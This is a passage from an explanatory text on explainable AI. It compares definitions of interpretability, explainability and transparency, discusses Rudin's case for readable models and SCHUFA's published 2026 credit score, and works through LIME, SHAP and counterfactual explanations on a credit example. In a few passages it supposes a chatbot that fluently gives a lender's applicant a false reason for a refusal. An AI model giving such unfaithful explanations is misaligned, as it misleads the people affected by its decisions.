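- Knowledge Limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended and when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

A clear letter that falsely blames missed payments satisfies the Explanation and Meaningful principles but fails Explanation Accuracy, which is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues stress that the accuracy of an explanation is different from the accuracy of the decision. A lender with an outdated utilisation figure could explain exactly how it arrived at 280 and still have refused someone it should have approved. To illustrate Knowledge Limits, Phillips and colleagues describe a bird classifier that is given a picture of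 an apple and should report that it found no bird.

Phillips and colleagues listed "self-interpretable models" as one kind of explainable algorithm, alongside post-hoc methods. Two years later, the NIST framework used "interpretability" to refer to the meaning of a system's outputs. Readers may therefore need to check which sense applies, even in publications from the same agency.

### Transparency as a separate notion

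Transparency concerns what information people receive about a system. The ISO/IEC draft, quoting the 2022 terminology standard, defines it as the property "that appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders". This information can include design choices, data sources, performance and limitations. The draft warns that disclosing some of this information can violate security, privacy or confidentiality. NIST's list is similar but also includes who made deployment decisions and when. NIST associates transparency with the question of "what happened".

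Neither definition requires anyone to be able to follow the model, so Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 more transparent by publishing its weights, even though people still can't follow how it works. Conversely, a lender can give an explanation with very little transparency if it keeps its formula secret but truthfully tells an applicant "with a utilisation of 30% we would have approved the loan".

For some people, transparency matters most. The applicant whose bank had raised the card limit needs to see the outdated utilisation figure, but not to understand the model. NIST notes that people often need transparency to get redress when an output is wrong. It adds that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, although these properties are harder to check in an opaque one.

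"Transparency" also has competing meanings. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, uses it to cover both interpretability and the justifiability of a system's design, use and outcomes. *Classifying XAI Methods to Resolve Conceptual Ambiguity* reports another usage, in which a model is transparent if the user can read its logic directly. Lipton's three tests are for transparency in this sense. A demand for a "transparent" credit model could therefore require the lender either to publish documents about its neural network or to stop using it.

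### How far the disagreement goes

Some people in the field also confuse explainability with interpretability. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on explaining software that processes text. The paper lists ten from industry and five from academia in one place, but nine and six in another. When asked to define the two words and tell them apart, seven of the 15 said the words were interchangeable.

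Even so, the participants' definitions had a lot in common. Ten of the 15 linked interpretability to understanding the model itself, including its internals, and ten described explainability as an account of an output, regardless of how the model works inside. Seven called the terms interchangeable, so at least two of them must also have associated interpretability with the model's internals. The practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms than the academics did. Most participants wanted common definitions, though the paper uses "explainability" for both concepts. The sample is small and comes from one branch of AI, and Dhaini and colleagues caution against generalising from it.

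Researchers also disagree about which property implies the other. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a proposal for describing all explanation methods in one framework, finds three positions in the literature:

- If a model's internal mechanisms are transparent, it can explain its outputs by default, so interpretable models are explainable.
- Explainable models are interpretable by default, but some interpretable models do not yield valid explanations.
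- The words are interchangeable.

One point of disagreement is whether a model can be interpretable but not explainable, which is possible only if interpretable models sometimes fail to yield valid explanations. Part of the disagreement may come from confusing necessary and sufficient conditions. Zhong describes the view that transparent models explain themselves as making interpretability a "prerequisite" for explainability, but a prerequisite is a necessary condition, and that view treats interpretability as sufficient. Gambhir and colleagues claim only that some interpretation is necessary. Zhong's review is not exhaustive, so it cannot show how common each position is.

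Zhong applies the words to what people do instead of using them to sort systems into two types. Interpreting is making sense of information, and explaining is constructing an account for someone else. A developer interprets the credit model and writes a letter explaining the refusal. The applicant then interprets the letter, perhaps differently from how the developer meant it. The ISO/IEC draft makes nearly the same distinction, treating an explanation as something expressed and an interpretation as something a person has understood.

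In the 2026 review *Formalising Explainability and Interpretability*, Pieri, Baryannis and Papadakis break published definitions of the two terms into "semantic units", or small pieces of meaning, and group the recurring ones under four headings: the AI system, the human user, their interaction, and the context. Their framework includes entries such as a model's inner working and its mapping from inputs to outputs. They conclude that the two concepts overlap and are "not cleanly separable in the literature". The definitions also differ in how formal and measurable they are, and in how much they depend on particular users.

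If the review is right, nobody will find the correct distinction by reading more definitions. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) suggests that consensus is lacking because several distinct communities have a stake in the subject. This fits the examples above, in which physicists want to connect a model with physical theory, while NIST writes for organisations that have to manage risks and deal with users.

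### Four cases that separate the definitions

The practical differences are easier to see if each definition has to classify the same cases. Suppose four lenders each refuse the applicant from the running example:

- The first uses the credit formula, which all its staff can follow, but sends a letter containing only the word "refused".
- The second uses a neural network that nobody can follow. It runs the network again with a utilisation of 30% and truthfully tells the applicant that this would have led to approval.
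- The third uses a network whose workings a few specialists have managed to understand, though they cannot put them into ordinary language.
- The fourth lets a chatbot decide. It fluently blames missed payments, which in fact had no effect on the decision.

The table shows how each definition would probably classify them. Several entries are judgement calls because most of the definitions don't specify who has to understand. The table has no row for the usage that treats the two words as synonyms, since both words would get the same answer.

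| Definition | Readable formula, applicant told nothing | Opaque model, accurate counterfactual | Network only specialists understand | Chatbot with a false reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin | Interpretable only | Explainable only | Explainable only | Explained, but wrongly |
| Gall | Both | Partly interpretable | Both, for specialists | Neither |
| NIST (2023) | Explainable; interpretable for staff | Partly interpretable | Explainable to specialists | Neither |
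| Gambhir and colleagues | Both, if lending knowledge supports the weights | Partly interpretable | Interpretable; explainable only if it fits lending knowledge | Neither |
| The Royal Society | Interpretable only | Partly explainable | Interpretable only | Neither |
| ISO/IEC (explainability only) | Explainable to staff | Partly explainable | Explainable to specialists | Not explainable |

Rudin's and Gall's definitions conflict most sharply over the accurate counterfactual, although both fit the facts. In Rudin's usage, the model is explainable but not interpretable, because it is opaque and comes with a post-hoc account. Gall's definitions give nearly the opposite result, because the applicant has learned one cause and its effect but nothing about the model's internal mechanics.

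"Explainable" can mean that someone could explain a model or that someone has done so. If a lender uses a readable formula, its staff could explain a refusal in a minute, so the model is explainable in the first sense, which is the ordinary meaning of "-able". But this doesn't help the applicant until the lender sends a letter that explains the refusal.

Whether the chatbot is called explainable or interpretable hardly matters, because the applicant needs to know whether the reason it gives is true. Only the four principles address this explicitly. The chatbot satisfies the Explanation and Meaningful principles, and may seem more helpful than the other lenders, but it fails Explanation Accuracy.

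### Whether the distinction does any work

In *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can tell whether a technical property, such as a small number of rules, captures it. Distinguishing interpretability from explainability does not help if neither word has a clear meaning.

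Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as a justified decision or the absence of discrimination. Calling the lack of interpretability "the problem" makes one possible solution look like the goal and hides the alternatives. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender refuses too many young applicants can compare refusal rates by age and investigate the consequences without interpreting the model. Krishnan prefers to discuss such aims directly wherever possible.

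The ISO/IEC specification partly supports this. It puts everything under one umbrella term, yet still gives guidance, organised around what developers, users, auditors and others want to achieve. Asking for the purpose first would also have prevented some of the misunderstandings above. "Tell refused applicants what they could change" is a much clearer instruction to a supplier than "make the model explainable".

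One reply is that the distinction can help people choose between explainability and interpretability, because different aims call for different properties. Gambhir and colleagues give examples from physics. Scientists often train a fast network to imitate a slow simulation that they already understand. They can tolerate an opaque network as long as they know, in physical terms, where it works and where it fails, which is explainability in the paper's sense. Interpretability matters most for a workflow that other scientists have to reproduce and debug. Krishnan could answer that the aims alone determine the choice in these examples and that the labels are only shorthand for them.

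The example of the two lenders is a stronger reply, because they have different problems and fixing one doesn't help with the other. The lender with the readable formula can solve its problem by writing a better letter, without changing the model. The lender with the opaque network already sends a useful letter, but its developers can check how the network will treat an unusual applicant only by running it. Someone who uses a single word for both problems can easily mistake progress on one for progress on the other. This argument justifies keeping two ideas separate, though it doesn't show that "interpretability" and "explainability" are the best names for them.

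Krishnan's demand for precision is harder to meet, because any definition that mentions understanding leaves unclear how much understanding is enough. Zhong concedes that the *GFGE* definitions are not measurement scales. A usable definition can still specify what a person must examine, who must understand it, and whether the account must be true.

### The usage adopted here

From here on, interpretability means the extent to which a person can follow, by examining a model itself, how it turns inputs into outputs. Explainability means the extent to which someone can give a particular audience a true and understandable account of a model's workings or outputs, by any means. Transparency means the disclosure of information about a system, whether or not anyone can understand it.

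This usage keeps interpretability close to what ten of the 15 interviewees meant by it. Explainability covers both readable and opaque models, as it does in the ISO/IEC specification, so a clear letter about the credit formula still counts as an explanation. Both properties come in degrees and depend on the person. The specialists' network is fairly interpretable for the specialists and not at all for the applicant. The opaque network with the accurate counterfactual has low interpretability but some explainability, because the lender can tell the applicant one true and useful thing about it.

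Including truth in the definition departs from common usage, since people speak of false explanations. "Explanation" therefore still means any account someone offers, true or not. The chatbot's reason is a bad explanation, and it does not make the chatbot any more explainable.

The main drawback of this choice is that it conflicts with the NIST framework. In a document based on that framework, a request for a lender to improve "interpretability" may mean describing why the model refused an applicant, which is explainability in the sense used here.

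## Using a readable model instead of explaining an opaque one

A lender that cannot explain its neural network can look for better explanations or replace the network with a model its staff can understand without a separate explanation. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions the lender should replace the network. Her argument depends heavily on the factual claim that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones.

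### Rudin's argument

Rudin published the argument in 2019, after posting a first version in 2018. It starts from the claim that a post-hoc explanation cannot match an opaque model everywhere, because one that did could replace the model. Rudin argues that an explanation that is sometimes wrong does harm when a decision affects someone's liberty, health or livelihood, and that readable models are often just as accurate as opaque ones. She concludes that people should use readable models for such decisions instead of explaining opaque ones.

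The first claim does not hold for a single fact that the lender has checked, but the argument requires only that explanations are sometimes wrong in ways their readers cannot detect. Suppose a network refuses an applicant mainly because of income, but the explanation gives credit utilisation as the reason. The applicant spends a year paying down the card, applies again and is refused again. The credit formula cannot mislead anyone in this way, because its explanation is the same sum that produced the score.

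In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson point out that machine learning developed on low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where a single mistake does little harm. In high-stakes decisions, even one false alarm or missed case may be too many. Their example is the California wildfires of 2018, when Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. They doubt that anyone ever needs a black box for a high-stakes decision.

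High stakes also make errors more harmful, which complicates this part of Rudin's argument. A readable model for screening 100,000 patients that is half a percentage point less accurate than an opaque one would give 500 more patients a wrong result. A hospital could reasonably accept worse explanations to avoid those errors. The case for readable models is therefore much easier to accept when they are as accurate as opaque ones.

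### How readable models work

The credit formula is a points table with one weight per feature. Tables used in practice usually sort each feature into bands, so that every utilisation from 0% to 30%, for example, earns the same points. A statistician can fit exact weights, such as −2.87 for utilisation, and round them to whole numbers, which may reduce accuracy. Alternatively, a computer can search among small whole numbers for the set of weights that fits the records best.

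A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a clerk reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. The lender's five-leaf tree from earlier fits into two rules and a default:

1. If utilisation is above 50% and income is 60 or less, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if credit history is under two years and income is 50 or less, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

The rules apply in order, so the second rule doesn't need to mention utilisation because the first has already covered everyone with high utilisation and a low income. Software usually grows a tree by finding the question that best separates good borrowers from bad ones, then repeating the search within each group. It never changes the first question, so the result may be worse than the best tree of the same size. Newer programs search for the best small tree or list as a whole, which takes far more computing.

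Additive models keep the sum of the credit formula but replace each weight with a curve:

Score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(utilisation) + f₃(years of history)

Each f is a curve that a person can inspect separately. Suppose the curve for utilisation deducts 10 points at 0%, nothing at 1%, 30 points at 30% and 180 points at 60%. Unlike a single weight of −3, this curve captures both the small penalty for using no credit and the steeper harm above 30%. Cutting utilisation from 60% to 30% gains the applicant 150 points, compared with 90 under the credit formula. The pneumonia model in which doctors found a dangerous pattern was of this type.

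A sum of separate curves cannot represent cases where the effect of one feature depends on another. In the rule list, an income of 55 is too low for someone with a utilisation of 60% but high enough for someone with 40%. An additive model can include such effects by giving a pair of features a joint grid of points, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 3 with three features to 66 with 12 and 4,950 with 100. Few people would call a model with 4,950 grids readable.

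### Many models that fit equally well

Records of past cases rarely single out one model. Suppose the lender has only four past borrowers:

| Income | Utilisation | Years of history | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 6 | Repaid |
| 50 | 30 | 8 | Repaid |
| 30 | 60 | 4 | Defaulted |
| 25 | 70 | 3 | Defaulted |

The credit formula gives the four applicants 400, 490, 280 and 220 points, so with a threshold of 350 it sorts them all correctly. The rules "approve if income is at least 35", "approve if utilisation is at most 50" and "approve if history is at least five years" also sort them correctly. A new applicant has an income of 60, a utilisation of 55 and two years of history. The formula gives 395 points, so it and the income rule approve, but the other two rules refuse, and the four records are not enough to determine which decision is right.

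More records would rule out some of these models. But real borrowers with identical figures sometimes behave differently, so no model predicts perfectly, and a great many come close to the best achievable accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

Rudin treats the effect as a reason for optimism, because a large set of accurate models may well contain a readable one. That is a good reason to search for one, though it doesn't guarantee success. The effect also creates a problem that readability does not solve. An applicant who understands the utilisation rule may still ask why the lender didn't choose the equally accurate income rule, under which the application would have succeeded.

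### Whether readable models are as accurate

The best-known evidence comes from criminal justice. Rudin presents a rule list, produced by a program Rudin and colleagues developed, that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which can use more than 130 items of information.

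This is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about readable models in general. Both methods are right only about two times in three. Rearrest depends on many things that aren't in a questionnaire or a criminal record, and when the inputs contain so little information, a complicated model can't predict much better than a simple one.

Broader comparisons on tabular data (data in rows and columns, like the lender's records) give the claim some support. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But opaque models keep improving. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, describe a neural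 network, trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, that beat carefully tuned ensembles of decision trees on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. A readable model that matches older opaque models may therefore still be less accurate than newer ones.

A lender can fit an additive model and a network to its own records and count how many more loans the additive model gets wrong, without settling whether readable models are less accurate in general. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* includes the complaint that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model, so they cannot know how much accuracy they would have lost by using one.

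Rudin's claim is weakest for images and language. A points table works for income, which means the same thing in every application, but it would be useless for pixels, because the top left pixel may show sky in one photograph and a wall in the next. For computer vision, Rudin suggests only that readable models might replace black boxes. One such model compares parts of a new picture with stored parts of old ones and adds up the similarities. It might label a bird partly because its wing resembles one in an earlier photograph. A person can follow the addition, but what counts as similar still depends on a neural network.

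The gap is wider for language. A table of word weights can sort complaints from compliments fairly well, but no readable model can write a competent letter, let alone match Kimi K3. A lender could have a language model read bank statements and pass facts such as "pays rent on time" to a points table. People could read the table, but nobody could follow how the language model arrived at those facts.

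### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

Credit scoring is close to an ideal case for Rudin's argument because the stakes are high, the data are tabular and the records are long. A national test came in March 2026 in Germany, where SCHUFA is the largest credit bureau. SCHUFA, a private company, holds data on about 68 million people. Banks, phone companies and online shops consult it before they lend or let someone pay later.

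SCHUFA's earlier scores were hard to follow largely because the company did not publish how it calculated them. Outsiders knew some of the factors. These included current loans, changes of address and the number of current accounts, credit cards and phone contracts, according to Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre. In 2022 SCHUFA offered an online simulator, but it gave only a superficial view of the scoring, according to Basic Thinking's *Score Simulator so will die Schufa ihr Image aufpolieren* (2022).

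SCHUFA's new score came out on 17 March 2026. Huertas writes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that it replaced about 250 data attributes with 12 criteria, after European court rulings had made the old secrecy hard to sustain. For the old score, BIIA, a trade association for the business information industry, mentions 250 "possible" criteria, while Hesse (2026) writes in *Neuer Schufa-Score* that about 100 were actually used.

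As SCHUFA describes it, each criterion earns points, and the points add up to a score between 100 and 999. Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, reproduces the full list from SCHUFA's website:

| Criterion | Points | What decides them |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None: 264 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | Three or more: 0 |
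| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | None or one: 99; four or more: 0 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 20 years or more: 94 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 15 years or more: 81 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 20 years or more: 69 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | None: 66; three or more: 0 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan, or three years at most: 61; over six years: 0 |
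| Mortgage | 0–55 | Current mortgage or guarantee: 55 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done: 38 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | None, or over two years old: 36 |
| Status of instalment loans | 0–19 | Repaid as agreed: 19; never had one: 9; still open or ended badly: 0 |

Huertas gives a scale that starts at 0 and a different list, which includes the consumer's age. The list above is more credible because its minimums add up to 100 and its maximums to 999, which matches SCHUFA's scale and leaves no points for age. Jäger also reports SCHUFA's statement that age, sex, origin and name do not affect the score.

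This is an additive model whose curves are step functions. For time at an address, SCHUFA gives no points for the first seven months and 6 points after that. The points then rise each year to 63 in the tenth year, and again to 75 at 15 years and 94 at 20.

Payment defaults carry the most points. SCHUFA counts a default when, among other conditions, someone has not paid an undisputed bill after at least two written reminders. Take a person with full marks on the other 11 criteria, which together are worth 735 points:

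| Situation | Points for this criterion | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| No default on record | 264 | 999 |
| Default not yet paid | – | No score |
| Default just settled | 100 | 835 |
| Settled one year ago | 135 | 870 |
| Settled two years ago | 152 | 887 |

While the bill remains unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells inquiring companies that a default exists. Once the person pays, SCHUFA calculates a score again, but it is 164 points lower than before. After three years, SCHUFA deletes a settled default that a company reported, and the person regains the remaining 112 points in one step. A consumer could not have learned any of this by studying the old scores. SCHUFA also lowers the score for 12 months after a debt collector's inquiry, but its page on this criterion doesn't give the number of points.

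Because the whole table is public, anyone can also compare seemingly unrelated criteria. Someone who moves house after 20 years at the same address loses 94 points, nearly as many as the 112 that someone still loses for a default settled two years ago.

Huertas reports SCHUFA's own figures on how the new score changed consumers' ratings. Of all consumers, 83% stayed in the same score class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down, mostly from "excellent" to "good". If those shares hold for all 68 million people on file, more than five million moved down. SCHUFA says that the new score still predicts well and that tests by its corporate customers confirmed this. If so, the 17% who changed class are a large-scale example of the Rashomon effect, though some of the changes may be due to where SCHUFA drew the class boundaries. Huertas gives no accuracy figures for either score, so the reform doesn't show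 whether making the score readable reduced its accuracy.

About a quarter of the companies that used SCHUFA's old scores have switched to the new one, and SCHUFA forecasts in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that about half will have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval before switching, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. Until then, a consumer may see a readable score while the bank uses an old one.

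### What people still could not understand

Complaints continued after the points were published. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), an analysis by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), draws on cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May 2026. The centres write up cases that strike them as unusual, and vzbv warns that these cases can't show how common a problem is. They do show what kinds of confusion can remain after a formula is published.

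Many of the people quoted wanted to know why their rating had dropped when nothing in their finances had changed. One person's rating had risen under the old system and fallen sharply a day later under the new one. The points table can show how the new score was reached, but explaining the drop would also require the old formula. Some who wrote to SCHUFA with specific questions received only general information about the procedure, or no answer.

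Another man had more than €300,000 in available funds, no debts and a score of 695. In his case, the table helps explain the score. None of the 12 criteria measures savings or income, and having no debts earns fewer points than one might expect. A mortgage is worth 55 points, and a properly repaid loan earns 10 more than never having had one. He must have lost the remaining points on criteria such as recent inquiries or time at an address. He can find out which, though the explanation may not satisfy him.

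Others understood a criterion and rejected it. One asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" SCHUFA answers that, statistically, people who have lived somewhere only briefly are more likely to get into payment difficulties. That is a reason to expect the criterion to predict defaults. Whether it is fair to count it against someone who moved for a job is a question of justification, which making the model readable does not settle.

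A 22-year-old complained to an advice centre that SCHUFA's score disadvantages young people. The score does not count age, but someone who got a first credit card at 18 cannot earn the full 81 points for it before 33. A newcomer to credit with no mortgage or instalment loan, whose address, card and bank contract are all too recent to earn points, can reach at most 690, even with full marks on everything else. Jäger reports SCHUFA's reply that two thirds of 18- to 25-year-olds are in the "good" or "excellent" class. A consumer advice centre quoted in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* considers the complaint only partly justified.

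### Scores outside the published table

In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA also sells scores and data that the 12 criteria do not cover. Summarising their findings, Hesse writes that since summer 2025 SCHUFA has offered lenders a separate mortgage score, which they request about 300 times a week, and that some large customers can buy extra data from a pool of 40 criteria. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) reports that the mortgage score uses different features and weights, and that SCHUFA plans more special models. SCHUFA denies breaking a promise, saying it never announced that it would offer only one score.

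Lenders have reason to use more than one model. As IT Finanzmagazin points out, judging a €500,000 mortgage exactly like a €5,000 consumer loan would also be a problem. Banks also add their own information, such as income. SCHUFA could still use different weights for mortgages and publish them in a points table, as it does for the standard score. Until then, mortgage applicants can check every point of their standard score but can't see how SCHUFA calculated the score the bank used.

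## Explanations computed after a decision and how far they are true to the model

A bank that scores mortgage applicants with a neural network has no points table to publish, but it can run the network as often as it likes. Software can use those runs to produce a post-hoc explanation of a single refusal. It may fit a simple formula to the network's scores for similar applicants, divide the score among the applicant's features, or search for a change that would have led to approval. The credit formula can be understood without these methods, so it is useful for checking what each one computes.

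### Fitting a simple formula near one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which treats the model as a function f that it can run but not open. To explain the output for an applicant x, LIME goes through these steps:

1. It makes up many cases by changing x at random.
2. It runs f on each of them.
3. It gives each case z a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance from x and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
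4. It fits a simple formula g to the results, so that close cases count most.

The fit makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum is large when g gets nearby cases wrong, and Ω penalizes complexity, usually by capping how many features g may use. Researchers call g a local surrogate. The made-up cases are copies of a text with some words missing, or copies of a photograph with some patches greyed out. With three numbers like the lender's, the software can move each one up and down.

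LIME recovers the credit formula's weights of 4, −3 and 10, because one linear formula can match another exactly. Each weight is a slope, the number of points the applicant would gain or lose for one more unit of that feature.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they could see which words each one used. They trained the classifiers on book and DVD reviews and limited each to ten words per review. LIME found more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence for small models but weaker evidence for large networks, where nobody knows which features the network used. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that if the model f bends sharply even close to the input x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the explanation g fits and showing the user that figure with it.

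Because LIME's first step is random, two runs on the same applicant can produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty introduced when LIME fits its formula. For stability, Sovrano and colleagues gave LIME one point out of five and gave four to SHAP, the best-known of the methods that divide up a score. Experts made these ratings by judgement rather than measurement, revising a first draft by ChatGPT.

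### Dividing the gap between two scores

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and that of a baseline, such as the average applicant.

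Let v(S) be the score when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and all others have the reference's values. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The formula is easier to follow as a procedure. Start from the reference and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the score moves when i switches. Do this for every possible order and take the average. The fraction with the factorials is just the share of orders in which the features in S switch before i and the rest after it.

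Three features can be switched in six orders, but in the credit formula each feature's effect is the same in all of them. Switching income from 40 to 30 lowers the score by 40 points whether or not utilisation has already changed. The Shapley values are therefore the same differences from the average applicant as before: −40 for income, −60 for utilisation and −20 for history. Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut for linear models, which multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

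For other models, the averaging takes a lot of computation as the number of features grows, because three features have eight combinations and 20 have more than a million. SHAP's general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of combinations and estimates the Shapley values with a weighted linear fit. This is LIME's procedure with a different weighting, which Lundberg and Lee derived rather than chose by rule of thumb.

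Their main argument for SHAP is a proof that only Shapley values meet three requirements. The contributions must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out that the proof assumes a definition of v(S). Different definitions can give very different attributions, which in their view makes the uniqueness result "meaningless".

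### How much depends on the reference

The credit formula shows how large the differences can be. Each row below is a correct set of Shapley values for the same refusal:

| Reference | Its score | Income | Utilisation | History | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (40, 40, 6) | 400 | −40 | −60 | −20 | −120 |
| Someone just approved (40, 50, 4) | 350 | −40 | −30 | 0 | −70 |
| All zeros | 300 | +120 | −180 | +40 | −20 |

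Utilisation is the main reason for the refusal when the applicant is compared with the average applicant, but income is the main reason when the comparison is with someone who barely qualified for a loan. If the reference values are all zero, a common default in software, income counts in the applicant's favour. A lender that would rather blame one feature than another can look for a reference that produces that result.

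According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), data in tables rarely offer a neutral reference point. In this case, the threshold suggests one. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) argues that when a decision depends on a particular output, the reference should be tied to that output. The applicant was refused for being 70 points short of 350, so that is the gap to explain, not the 120-point one. Many different people score exactly 350, so the threshold alone doesn't determine which of them to use as the reference. SHAP users often avoid choosing one person by averaging over a set of past applicants. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) finds that a single reference is perhaps easier to understand but notes that someone still has to choose it.

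The result also depends on which output the method explains. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the most important feature, and even the sign of a contribution, can differ depending on whether the method explains a model's probability or its yes-or-no decision. If the lender explains the decision, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, with the average applicant as the reference, utilisation gets −2/3, and income and history get −1/6 each. Income contributed twice as much as history to the score, but they contribute equally to the decision because neither can cause a refusal unless another feature has already lowered the score.

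Correlated features raise a harder problem because SHAP can give credit to a feature the model does not use. In SHAP's original definition, v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. Suppose everyone in the lender's records first borrowed at 18, and age has no connection with income or utilisation. The lender then learns exactly as much from the applicant's age, 22, as from the four-year credit history. The two features split the −20 equally, so age gets −10 although it is not in the formula. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a similar example, in which an unused feature gets as much credit as the feature it is correlated with.

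The alternative is to fill in the missing features from the reference as if they were independent, as in the table above. An unused feature then always gets zero, but the calculation may run the model on people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 15 years of credit history. An applicant who saw −10 for age would conclude that the lender uses age, so the second version is safer for a refusal letter.

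In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They trace many disagreements between methods to a few choices like these, and want anyone who publishes attributions to state those choices. For the lender, that would mean writing "compared with our average applicant" next to the −60.

### Searching for the smallest change

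Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a kind of explanation that avoids dividing up the score. With European data protection law in mind, they suggested telling people which different values would have led to a different result, and ideally the closest such values. The search looks for a made-up applicant x′ that minimises

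λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the score needed and d is the distance between the real and the made-up applicant. The number λ sets how much missing the target counts compared with moving further away. The software solves the problem, raises λ and solves it again, until x′ is near enough to the target.

Distance needs a common unit, because ten thousand in income and ten points of utilisation are not the same size of change. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median in the data, and add up the results:

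d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The refused applicant needs 70 more points. A utilisation of about 36.7, an income of 47.5 or a credit history of 11 years would each be enough on its own. If the median absolute deviations are 20 for utilisation, 10 for income and 3 for history, the distances are 1.17, 1.75 and 2.33, so the search changes utilisation, which has the smallest distance. It stops 8.3 points short of the threshold when λ is 0.001 and 0.8 points short when λ is 0.01.

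If utilisation varied less among applicants and income varied more, say with deviations of 10 and 15, the distances would be 2.33 and 1.17, and the lender would instead advise the same applicant to earn more. This distance measure also favours changing few features. That keeps the message short, but an applicant may find it easier to earn 10 more and cut utilisation by 10 points, which also adds exactly 70 points. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

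The closest change is not always one that a person can make. An applicant with four years of credit history can only wait for it to reach 11. In a test on law students' grades, some of the counterfactuals changed a student's race, which exposed a bias in the network but gave the student nothing to act on. With photographs, the same kind of search finds pixel changes that people can barely see but that change the picture's label. Wachter and colleagues therefore think that whether x′ is possible matters at least as much as how close it is, and they do not consider the method ready for images.

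Even a counterfactual that the lender has checked by running the model holds only for that version of the model, and only if nothing else about the applicant changes.

### A second model with one extra rule

Suppose the lender adds a rule to the credit formula that subtracts a further 60 points if income is below 35 and utilisation is above 50. Both conditions apply to the refused applicant, whose score drops to 220. The average applicant still scores 400.

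| | Credit formula | With the extra rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's score | 280 | 220 |
| Slopes for income, utilisation, history | +4, −3, +10 | +4, −3, +10 |
| Shapley values for income, utilisation, history | −40, −60, −20 | −70, −90, −20 |
| Utilisation that brings approval | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| Income that brings approval | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Years of history that bring approval | 11 | 17 |

The order of switching now matters. Switching income to the applicant's value before utilisation removes 40 points, because a low income alone does not trigger the rule. Switching it after utilisation removes 100. Each case occurs in half of the six orders, so income gets the average, −70. Utilisation removes either 60 or 120 points and gets −90. The formula splits the rule's 60-point penalty equally between the two features, which is reasonable, since neither would have caused it alone.

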